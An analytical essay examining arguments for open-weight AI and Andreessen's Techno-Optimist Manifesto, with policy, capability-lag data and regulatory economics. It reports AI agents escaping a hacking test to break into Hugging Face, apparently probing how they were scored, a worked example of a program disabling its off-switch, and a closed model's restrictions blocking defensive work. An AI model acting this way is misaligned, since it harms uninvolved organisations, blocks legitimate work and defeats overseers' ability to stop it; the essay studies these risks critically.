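Outsiders can test an open model's behaviour more thoroughly than a closed model's, because they need nobody's permission and can examine the model's internal activity. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter that a16z and 24 other companies and organisations signed on 24 July, relies on this advantage when it describes openness as possibly one of the most important paths to AI safety. But a developer can also give testers private access to the weights before publishing them, and can still hold the model back if the testers find something dangerous.

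### The claim that the industry had solved the black-box problem

Andreessen answered the objection that nobody can read weights by telling the Senate forum that the industry had solved the problem. Casado's version was that people who want safety rules often call AI models "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can explain, but that recent advances "have now solved this problem, ensuring the integrity of open source code models". Neither man cited a result. The claim was false when they made it, and researchers who work on the problem have contradicted it ever since.

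Their field is called interpretability. One of its main difficulties is that a single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to re-describe the model's activity as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. They then look for what the texts that activate each feature have in common. In May 2024, five months after Casado's statement, Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. They cautioned that they had found only a small part of what the model had learned, and that finding the rest this way would take more computing power than it took to train the model.

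In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced some of the steps by which a later model reached its answers and found, for instance, that the model chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each short prompt took hours of work. The next month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that developers do not understand how their own models work. He hoped that by 2027 interpretability could reliably detect most problems in a model.

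Others have grown less hopeful about complete explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that features of this kind did worse than a much simpler method at spotting harmful requests. In December, the team said it was turning from fully reverse-engineering models to more modest and practical goals.

The field has made progress since 2023, and some of it depended on open models. But in 2026 nobody can certify a large model as safe by examining its weights. AISI measures what models can do by giving them tasks. In July, Amodei called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, which would hardly be necessary if developers could tell from the weights whether a model was safe.

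### Whether many AIs are safer than a few

Another argument for openness is that it spreads powerful AI among many organisations, which would help even if nobody understood the models. If only two or three companies have powerful models, one break-in, one mistake or one bad owner could affect everyone. Nvidia and its fellow signatories call such models "single points of failure". If thousands of organisations have comparable systems, those used for defence can counter those used for attack, and no company or government can easily dominate the rest. This is the movement's older claim that many developers would contain a dangerous AI better than one authority could.

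The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* describes an incident that gives the argument some support. In July 2026, OpenAI, a closed developer, disclosed that some of its most advanced models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with a leading closed model, but the model's safety restrictions blocked the work. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Closed companies could avoid blocking such work by giving trusted defenders less restricted versions of their models, but the defenders would then depend on those companies' decisions.

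Whether wide access makes people safer overall depends on how it affects both attack and defence. Suppose that n people have a capable model without safeguards, and that each has an independent probability p of causing a disaster in a given year. The probability of at least one disaster is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person with the technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out a successful attack in a given year, the risk of at least one attack that year is about 1 percent with ten people and 63 percent with a thousand. If better defences stop 99 out of every 100 attempts, the risk from the thousand people falls to about 1 percent. Spreading the technology therefore makes the world safer only if it strengthens defence faster than it adds attackers.

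Amodei doubts that this will happen everywhere. In Anthropic's reply to the July letter, he writes that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. Anthropic sells closed models and so gains from doubts about open ones, but the difference in timing is real. Even Moderna's vaccine took most of a year to reach the public after it was designed. Defenders are better placed in computer security, where they can sometimes publish a fix within hours, though many organisations then take months to install it.

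Even if many people use open-weight models, their AIs may not differ much. If most developers build on the same few models, their systems will share the same flaws, and one trick may defeat all of them. The argument from variety supports having many independently trained models, which several competing closed companies could also provide.

### Releases that nobody can take back

AISI notes that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor misuse or withdraw the model, and that users can often easily undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Recent open models rarely refused AISI's testers in any case. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 held up comparatively well against prompts meant to bypass its safeguards, but added that users who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards no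 matter how robust they are.

Nvidia and the other signatories concede most of this. They write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of the weights after release. But they argue that prohibition would be the wrong response, because defenders need the same capabilities.

Andreessen compares AI with plutonium, and he is right that nobody could remove a model from the world's computers without intolerable surveillance. But that is a reason for care before a release. Training a leading model requires thousands of specialised chips, which governments can count and whose export they already control. A rule about what a few dozen companies may publish would therefore not require monitoring every laptop.

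Punishing misuse has a similar limit. It suits ordinary crimes, where the police can find the offender and a court can impose a penalty in proportion to the harm. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that the threat of a lawsuit deters people poorly if they could not pay for the damage or would probably not be caught. Someone with $100,000 who risks causing $1 billion of damage can lose only one ten-thousandth of that amount in court. Prison adds some deterrence, but little for people who expect to die in the attack or who act from a country that will not extradite them. For this reason, most countries control access to dangerous pathogens instead of relying on the law against murder.

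### How far open models lag behind

The danger of an irreversible release depends on how capable open models are. On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models since January had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months, or 7 points.

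Neither figure is very precise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 (Epoch's confidence interval is 148.4 to 159.3), while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5 (150.8 to 161.4). The intervals overlap, so the scores don't show which model is better. The four-month lag may also understate the gap, since 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability.

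AISI's July 2026 study concerns hacking. Its testers gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that require deep expertise, and allowed five attempts at each. They also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
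|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, combined index | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability appears to have shrunk. AISI is more confident in its result for the short tasks than in its result for the simulated networks, because it has only a few such networks and they lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

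Past lags may not predict the next one. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, open models would match them between August and November. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests in July, placed Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent leading models.

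The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, sees the lag between closed and open models as a warning period. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he puts it at about six months, during which people can see from closed models what open ones will soon be able to do. He doubts that open weights will last in the long run but would not ban them now. He argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly to small ones, and that an AI that makes terrorists twice as effective will come before one that makes them a thousand times more effective. A ban could therefore follow the first minor attack. He admits that AI might improve too fast for a minor attack to happen first.

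A ban after an attack would also leave the model used in that attack in circulation. Alexander's plan works if the models people already have by then can do only limited damage, but it fails if the first dangerous model released can cause a catastrophe.

### China's open models

In June 2023, Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI and proposed Ronald Reagan's strategy, "We win, they lose." This was a better argument for speed than for openness. A company that publishes its model's weights gives them to Chinese laboratories and the Chinese army at the same time as everyone else. The United States would then have no advantage in using that model, though it could still lead in training the next one.

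By 2026 the leading open models were Chinese. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), which sets out a16z's current position, reports that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. It also reports that Chinese open models made up as much as 30 percent of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded more than 700 million times by January 2026. These numbers are rough. Ramaswamy and Perault do not explain where the 80 percent comes from. The 30 percent comes from a study with OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly. Automated systems inflate the download count by downloading the same model repeatedly. But the direction is clear enough. Both models that AISI picked as candidates for the strongest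 open-weight hacker were Chinese, and CAISI had already noted in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, that more and more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier.

China's lead in open models counts against the claim that freedom from regulation keeps America ahead, since the United States never restricted open weights. Ramaswamy and Perault blame the threat of restrictions, which they think probably discouraged American developers after 2022. That may have had some effect, but China regulates AI services more strictly and still leads. A simpler explanation is that the leading American companies earn a great deal by selling access to closed models, while Chinese companies that are behind have more to gain from giving their models away.

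The same fear of China is now also a reason to restrict open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the July letter followed the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration had considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and the administration accuses the laboratories of doing this without permission. In November, Reuters reported that officials were discussing a rule, not yet adopted, that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Freedom Bunker (2026), which relayed the report, noted that Airbnb uses Qwen in customer service.

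Amodei thinks the main danger is an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States, and that a ban on Chinese open models would not address it. In his view, the most dangerous model might be one that Chinese engineers train in secret and give only to the army. He would rather stop China from buying advanced chips and from distilling American models on an industrial scale. He adds that a ban on business use would do little to prevent misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses.

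Chinese open models strengthen one part of the case for releasing American ones. If a criminal can already download a Chinese model, an equally capable American model adds little to what he can do. This reasoning does not extend to releasing the best closed American models, which are well ahead of anything he can already download.

### How a16z argues now

Ramaswamy and Perault have changed the argument about China to support open models, basing it on whose models are widely used rather than who has the best one. They argue that developers around the world will build on whichever open models are cheap and easy to modify, and that the country supplying them will shape the technology's norms and incentives. They want American models to be that "default layer". Because wide use is now the aim, this argument avoids the difficulty with giving weights to rivals. But they may overstate the danger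 of using Chinese models. A company that runs Qwen on its own computers need not send data to China, and Alibaba cannot switch the model off. Hidden flaws, political bias and reliance on China for the next version remain reasonable worries.

The two authors also ask for much more from the state than Andreessen, who wrote that startups should receive no government assistance. They propose that agencies buy open-source products where appropriate, fund open models and research, and provide public computing power. In a16z's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), the firm describes itself as a leading investor in open-source AI developers, who would receive some of that support.

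They are more careful about safety than Andreessen and Casado were in 2023, and do not repeat the claim that the industry has solved the black-box problem. They rely instead on "marginal risk", the harm that open release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or other tools. The US Commerce Department used this standard in a 2024 report, which advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them. The standard is sensible, since it would be unfair to blame an open model for advice that anyone can find in a library. But marginal risk changes as models improve, so a finding about 2024 models is weak evidence about 2026 models.

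They still want lawmakers to regulate harmful use rather than development, and they oppose holding open developers liable for what others do with their models. They also warn against "bans in disguise", such as a law that requires developers to revoke a licence, because nobody can revoke an open-source licence. They are right about the effect of such a law, but critics' main complaint about open weights is similar, that a developer cannot take back a model that turns out to be dangerous.

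Amodei and the signatories of the July letter disagree less than their public quarrel suggested. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a ban on open models as a category. He wants the law to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and to exempt the weaker ones that startups and universities make. The signatories accept that the risks are real, but ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harms. The hard case is an open model that fails a safety test before anyone has been hurt. Under Andreessen's 2023 plan, its developer could still publish it, and the law would apply only after somebody misused it.

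## How the Manifesto treats AI safety critics

Andreessen thinks most people who warn about AI deserve little attention. The Manifesto contains hardly any argument against them and mainly puts their vocabulary on a list of enemies. He gives his reasons in the June 2023 essay, where he claims that AI cannot have goals, that fear of it is a moral panic, that nobody can test the predictions of disaster, and that the people who make them are either naive or self-interested.

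### "The Enemy"

In the section "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that techno-optimists' enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He claims that a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and life for six decades under various names. The text on a16z's website lists twelve: existential risk, sustainability, ESG (environmental, social and governance standards for companies), the Sustainable Development Goals, social responsibility, stakeholder capitalism, the Precautionary Principle, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management, de-growth and the limits of growth. Andreessen calls them "zombie ideas", many of them derived from communism. The other enemies he names include stagnation, central planning, monopolies, censorship and the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview".

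Of the twelve, he argues only against the Precautionary Principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. He writes that it would have prevented almost all progress since the discovery of fire, and that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power. He has a point about nuclear power, which by common estimates kills hundreds of times fewer people than coal per unit of electricity. But historians usually trace the principle to West German policy on air pollution in the early 1970s. In its best-known version, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A rule that banned everything not yet proven safe would stop most progress, but critics who want developers to test models for particular dangers don't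 need such a rule.

The list also groups together people who disagree with one another, and someone can favour one of its causes while rejecting the others. Supporters of degrowth want rich economies to shrink, while Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, hopes that superintelligence will let people live for more than a thousand years. Trust and safety is the technology industry's name for keeping fraud, harassment and child abuse off its services.

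Andreessen doesn't keep to his distinction between ideas and people. He calls the expert worldview "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable", but "unelected" describes people, not ideas. He says that people "captured" by the zombie ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, a term associated with Nietzsche for resentment that turns into a system of values. He also says they live in a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". These descriptions, along with his remark that preventing life-saving AI is a form of murder, come close to attacking his opponents' characters. But he proposes to persuade them, not to silence them, and the section ends by inviting everyone to join.

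### Moral panic

In the June essay, Andreessen argues that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, a "social contagion" that convinces people the new invention will destroy the world or society. As evidence he cites the Pessimists Archive, which collects old alarms about new inventions. He accepts that many technologies have had bad effects and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to fear, but he says panic inflates reasonable concerns until nobody can think about them clearly.

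But if every important technology causes a panic, people would panic about AI whether or not it was dangerous, so the panic isn't evidence either way. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted that a technology would do harm, and where the Pessimists Archive kept those cases.

Several past warnings about technology have proved correct. In 1925 the American doctor Alice Hamilton warned that lead in petrol would poison the public, but the United States didn't ban it from road vehicles until 1996. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and in 1985 other scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Hamilton, Molina and Rowland each described how the harm would happen, so that other people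 could check. The history of false alarms is a good reason to be sceptical of a new warning until someone produces evidence of this kind, but it can't disprove that evidence.

Many of the people worried about AI also helped to build it, unlike most people who feared electric light. Andreessen explains their behaviour by citing John von Neumann, who said of Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. He advises readers to watch what such people do and ignore what they say.

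### Whether something lifeless can have goals

Andreessen's main argument that AI won't cause human extinction is that it has no wants or goals, and so no wish to kill anyone, "because it's not alive". He adds that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply by an admirer of Andreessen, singles out this argument for packing many questionable assumptions into one short sentence.

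The critics reply that the danger depends on what a system does, and that a system can do harm without being alive or feeling anything. A chess program is not alive, but it picks moves that lead to checkmate, and if its opponent blocks one route it finds another. In this sense it has a goal, and people can predict that it will win without settling whether it "wants" to.

Safety researchers add that many different goals give a system the same reasons to misbehave. Suppose a program earns 100 points for finishing a task, and there is a 10 percent chance that its operator will switch it off first. Leaving the switch alone earns it 90 points on average, while disabling the switch earns it 100. A system that only maximised its points would therefore disable the switch, even if it had no fear of death and its task was sorting invoices. Its designer could remove this incentive by subtracting 20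 points for touching the switch, but she would have to think of this in advance, along with every other way the program might avoid being stopped.

Andreessen makes a better argument in the same passage, that evolution shaped animals to struggle for survival but did not shape AI that way. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will be jealous or hungry for power for its own sake. But it doesn't rebut the example of the switch, in which the program protects itself only because that helps it finish the task.

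Some critics also overstate their case when they argue that a language model must have a goal because its developer trained it to predict text as accurately as possible. Developers use a training target to adjust a model, but the finished model need not pursue that target, just as people do not spend their lives trying to have as many descendants as possible. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model pursues goals consistently, and which ones, but Andreessen rules out that possibility in advance because of what AI is made of.

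Andreessen isn't consistent about this, as Jacobs noticed. Earlier in the essay, he promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate". He could defend this as a description of how the tutor will behave, whatever it is like inside, but then critics may describe harmful behaviour in the same way.

### Testable predictions

Andreessen calls the fear of extinction unscientific. He asks what hypothesis anyone could test, what result would refute it, and how people would know they were entering a "danger zone". He says believers mostly answer that nobody can prove it won't happen.

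These questions are fair, and the answer he attributes to believers is bad. A prediction of extinction is also unusually hard to test, because nobody would be left to record that it came true, and the absence of a disaster shows very little. Suppose one person thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years, another thinks the chance is 0.1 percent, and an onlooker considers them equally likely to be right. If ten years pass safely, the onlooker should still give the first person a 47 percent chance of being right, because both thought survival was likely.

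Predictions about the steps that would lead to a disaster are more useful. A good one specifies the kind of system, the conditions, the behaviour and a date. For example, a critic might give a 60 percent chance that within three years an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) will break into an outside organisation's computers without being told to. A sceptic might put the chance at 5 percent. The onlooker's confidence in the critic's account of how agents behave should then rise from 50 to about 92 percent if the break-in happens, and fall to about 30 percent if it doesn't. That account is only one part of the argument for extinction risk.

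The danger from AI would be smaller than critics think if more capable models became steadily more obedient, even in tests they could not detect, and if accidents became rarer without tighter controls. Andreessen does not say what evidence would count against his own beliefs. He writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", and no amount of unemployment in any one year could refute that prediction.

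According to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a more advanced swarm of agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that took over the whole internet and did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. We will know by September 2027 whether this has happened, but he said only that it *could*, so he won't have been wrong if it doesn't. A probability would have made the warning more useful. If someone makes many forecasts at 20 percent, others can check whether about a fifth of them come true.

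### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents and reported the next month that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. Those agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their hacking test was scored.

This bears directly on Andreessen's argument. The agents were not alive, and nothing suggests that they hated anyone, yet they committed what would be a serious crime if a person did it. They had been given a scored task, and their target was an organisation that had nothing to do with the test. Safety critics had predicted this kind of behaviour for years. The behaviour also contradicts Andreessen's assurance that AI is "controlled by people", at least until OpenAI noticed and intervened.

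It is much weaker evidence for extinction. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, so they were already doing something close to the forbidden act, and people eventually stopped them. OpenAI may also be partly to blame for building a test that its agents could leave. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto raises the possibility that the year's many hacks came from ordinary negligence across the industry rather than from a technology that nobody can control. If careless containment is the cause, better containment should end such incidents, but if they continue as containment improves because more capable agents find new ways out, the critics' explanation becomes more likely.

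The incident also helps answer Andreessen's question about how to recognise a danger zone. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Amodei as saying that the models of 2023 were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks and could not act coherently as agents. On that view, Andreessen was right that the systems he was writing about could not do what people feared, but wrong to treat this as a permanent fact about software.

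### Cults and thought police

Andreessen says that it is not enough to impugn people's motives, but then says he will question the motives of those who fear extinction from AI because he considers their position so extreme. His example is the call for airstrikes on data centres. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban, but few other critics have gone that far.

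Andreessen also describes concern about AI risk as a cult. He takes a definition of millenarianism, the belief that society will be transformed, that only dramatic events can change it and that a devout group will survive, and inserts AI into each part. But this method works on almost any movement with large hopes. Andreessen himself foresees a "straight spiral up to a material utopia", which governments may prevent unless people fight for it. The political scientist Henry Farrell counted the phrase "We believe" 113 times in the Manifesto and compared it to the Nicene Creed. Neither comparison shows whether AI is dangerous. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but still objected that Andreessen raised the question and answered only that people who think it will are in a cult.

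The essay also explains why the Manifesto lists "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among its enemies. Andreessen has watched governments and activists press social media companies to remove more and more content, and he expects the same people to decide what AI may say. He accepts that some content, such as child pornography, should be off limits everywhere. But he thinks any system for restricting speech must keep expanding, and he writes that the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability".

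Censorship is a reasonable worry, especially if most people come to get their information through a few AI systems, but it isn't inevitable. American courts allowed far more sexual content in books in 1970 than in 1920, even though obscenity laws had given officials a framework for banning such books. And testing whether a model can break into a bank doesn't restrict anyone's opinions. Andreessen links AI safety to censorship by claiming that "AI alignment" is the newer term of people worried about harmful speech, but researchers worried about loss of control had used the term for years, and many of them have no interest in policing what people say.

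### How readers received the Manifesto

Tobias Lütke, the co-founder of Shopify, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, praised the Manifesto. James Pethokoukis, who had just published a book in favour of faster progress, wrote in fasterplease's *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had not yet found a word in the Manifesto that he disagreed with.

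Others shared the Manifesto's optimism but disliked its treatment of opponents. Nate Silver agreed with 84 percent of its statements and thought many of the rest exaggerated, so his objection to accelerating AI is hard to attribute to hostility towards technology. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, admired Andreessen's enthusiasm but complained that he cited 56 allies and nobody who disagreed, showed little respect for data, and declared anyone who differed from him immoral and an enemy. This is somewhat harsher than the text, which describes the enemies as ideas rather than people, but it is easy to see why Marcus read it that way. The physicist Mark Buchanan, another self-described techno-optimist, pointed out that much of the most useful new technology, such as safer ways to make and recycle plastic, serves the "sustainability"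 that Andreessen condemns.

Marcus's 56 allies are the Manifesto's "patron saints", and several of them would make awkward allies on this point. Bertrand Russell spent his last decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, and in 1955 he and Albert Einstein warned that such weapons might end the human race. Von Neumann published the essay "Can We Survive Technology?" the same year. Nordhaus won his Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change and favours a carbon tax. All three thought a technology could do great good and still need restraint.

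Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen on friendly terms in February 2023, published a detailed reply to Andreessen's views on AI, stressing that AI systems might become more powerful than any human. Andreessen blocked him on Twitter. Andreessen had no obligation to debate anyone, but the Manifesto praises "free discourse" and prefers unanswerable questions to answers that nobody may challenge.

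Journalists thought the tone had damaged the cause. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) described most of the text as a statement of his long-held faith in technology, but argued that he went too far near the end, where he lists enemies. Rachyl Jones's Fortune article *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism* (2023) portrayed other technologists as trying to rescue the idea from its best-known defender.

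### Baptists and Bootleggers

The charge of self-interest deserves the most attention because it comes from a respectable theory of regulation. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Andreessen tells the story as one about Prohibition, a broader ban.

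Yandle reached this idea through his work as a government economist in the 1970s. He had expected to teach regulators how to achieve their aims at a lower cost. He was surprised to find that many of them already knew a good deal of economics, and that some companies feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He concluded that these companies wanted protection from competition, and that a rule could provide it while the public believed it served only the common good.

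*Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, which Yandle wrote sixteen years after the first article, explains what each side contributes. The Baptists give politicians a moral reason to act and later make sure officials enforce the law, while the Bootleggers supply money. Yandle stresses that Bootleggers care about a rule's details. They would not support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, because they want less competition, not less alcohol. His best example is a 1977 American law that required all new coal-fired power stations to install expensive smoke-cleaning equipment, even if they burned clean coal. Environmentalists welcomed it, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because power stations then had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. Yandle's signs of such an alliance include stricter standards for newcomers, exemptions for existing firms, and rules that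 prescribe a particular technology instead of a result.

The theory explains why some laws pass and take the form they do. It doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol or that the environmentalists are wrong about smoke, and Andreessen concedes that Baptists may be right.

Andreessen then applies the term broadly, saying that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger and that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". But Yandle's Bootleggers make money because a law keeps out their competitors, and a university researcher who studies AI risk gains no such advantage. By Andreessen's looser standard, a cancer researcher would be a Bootlegger too. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence and found a Stanford group that had reported many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern. The standard would also disqualify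 Andreessen himself, since he makes his living investing in technology companies.

Pointing out someone's motive doesn't refute an argument whose premises other people can check. If a company that sells smoke detectors says a building has faulty wiring, an electrician can open the wall and look. Motives matter more when people have to take the speaker's word. If an AI company announces a frightening result from a private test and won't let outsiders repeat it, people should consider what the company stands to gain.

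### The calls to pace development in 2026

When Andreessen wrote the manifesto, executives were asking governments to regulate their industry while expanding it as fast as they could. In 2026 some of them asked to slow down. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* traces the change to the summer, when a letter on pacing and the Hugging Face break-in reached a public already angry about data centres. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. Rod Trent reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that Coxon said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years.

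On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers could make them safe. He proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that leading companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments eventually seek an international agreement that includes China. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the general aim. Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping.

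Others made the Bootlegger charge almost at once. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the proposal self-serving because competitors were catching up with the leading companies. He also suggested that talk of danger was useful publicity for companies preparing to go public. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, said that if Anthropic and OpenAI really thought their unreleased models were dangerous, they could agree not to build them without asking regulators for special treatment. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

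It is harder to establish how Andreessen and Verdon answered, though Andreessen's views shortly before the calls are on record. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, Andreessen and Ellis (2025) still presented AI as something best understood as code and compared fears of it to the debates about nuclear power. In April 2026, in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argued more moderately that eight billion people take a long time to adapt, so both utopians and doomers expect change too soon. This is a sensible point about jobs and growth, but the July break-in began inside a developer's own test, so it did not depend on how quickly people adopt AI.

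Verdon and bayeslord's 2022 principles would be a reason to oppose a coordinated slowdown, because it would make the leading companies behave alike. They would be a much weaker reason to oppose one company's choice to slow down, since that adds to the variety they promote.

### Whether the Bootlegger charge fits

A general slowdown would help the leading companies. If a developer four months of work ahead of its nearest rival cuts its speed by a quarter, the rival catches up in 16 months, but if every developer makes the same cut, the rival never catches up. So Burry is right that the leaders could profit from a rule that binds everyone, and Sacks is right that a company can show its sincerity by slowing down alone.

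But a sincere person would also want a rule that binds everyone. If only the most careful developer slows down, a less careful one soon builds the same system, and the world is no safer. Baptists and Bootleggers would therefore make the same request, so Yandle's method for telling them apart is to look at the details and at who bears the cost.

The record is mixed on those grounds. Placing evaluators inside the largest companies would mainly burden those companies, and Amodei has said that weaker models from startups and universities should be exempt, which is the reverse of Yandle's stricter standards for newcomers. OpenAI paused much of its development work for about two weeks in August, at its own expense. ynet also reports that Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, which weakens the theory that he was advertising them, though he could still sell them later. The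 charge fits Coxon least, since NDTV reported that he left Anthropic before his shares had vested.

The request for antitrust waivers looks more like bootlegging. Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree on how fast they will improve their products, because such agreements harm customers. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wanted an exemption so that the leading laboratories could coordinate, while Altman saw no need to wait for one. An exemption could improve safety, but without outside supervision it could also let the laboratories act as a cartel. Yandle had also seen Bootleggers pose as Baptists, and noted that Enron, which had a renewable energy business, endorsed President Clinton's plan to fight global warming, which included $3.6 billion in tax credits.

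In October, Anthropic faced criticism from the other side. According to *AI #191*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants stronger AI regulation, somebody leaked a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress, similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. A company that wanted to keep out newcomers would have more reason to ask for strict and expensive rules. A weak bill suggests that the company is trying to limit the burden on itself, which is also self-interest, but of the ordinary kind that Yandle found he could not assume.

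Andreessen's advice to watch what these people do is sound, but following it requires a way to measure whether they have slowed down. Nathan Lambert, a guest on ChinaTalk, argued that nobody can measure the frontier. In November, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that OpenAI had published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved over time and proposed using them to measure pace. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Perplexity would show a slowdown in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, but a company could keep it constant and still make its agents much more capable in the later stages.

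## Who profits, and how the money entered politics

Andreessen advises readers to look at what AI safety critics stand to gain, so it is fair to ask the same of him and his allies. Company announcements, official filings and news reports document some of their ownership stakes and board seats. Their motives are harder to establish, since outsiders can usually only infer why someone holds a view. A profit motive would not show that either side is wrong.

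### What the advocates own

Venture capital firms invest other people's money in young companies and usually keep about a fifth of the profits. In January 2026 a16z raised more than $15 billion, equal to over 18 percent of all venture capital invested in the United States the year before, according to MPost's *a16z Raises Over $15B To Back AI And Crypto Projects* (2026). If those funds doubled in value, the firm's share on the usual terms would be about $3 billion. In August the firm added a $1.1 billion fund for AI chips, data centres and robots, as Asianet Newsable's *a16z launches $1.1B 'Machine Age Fund' to boost AI infrastructure* reports. The firm would therefore gain a great deal from rapid growth in AI.

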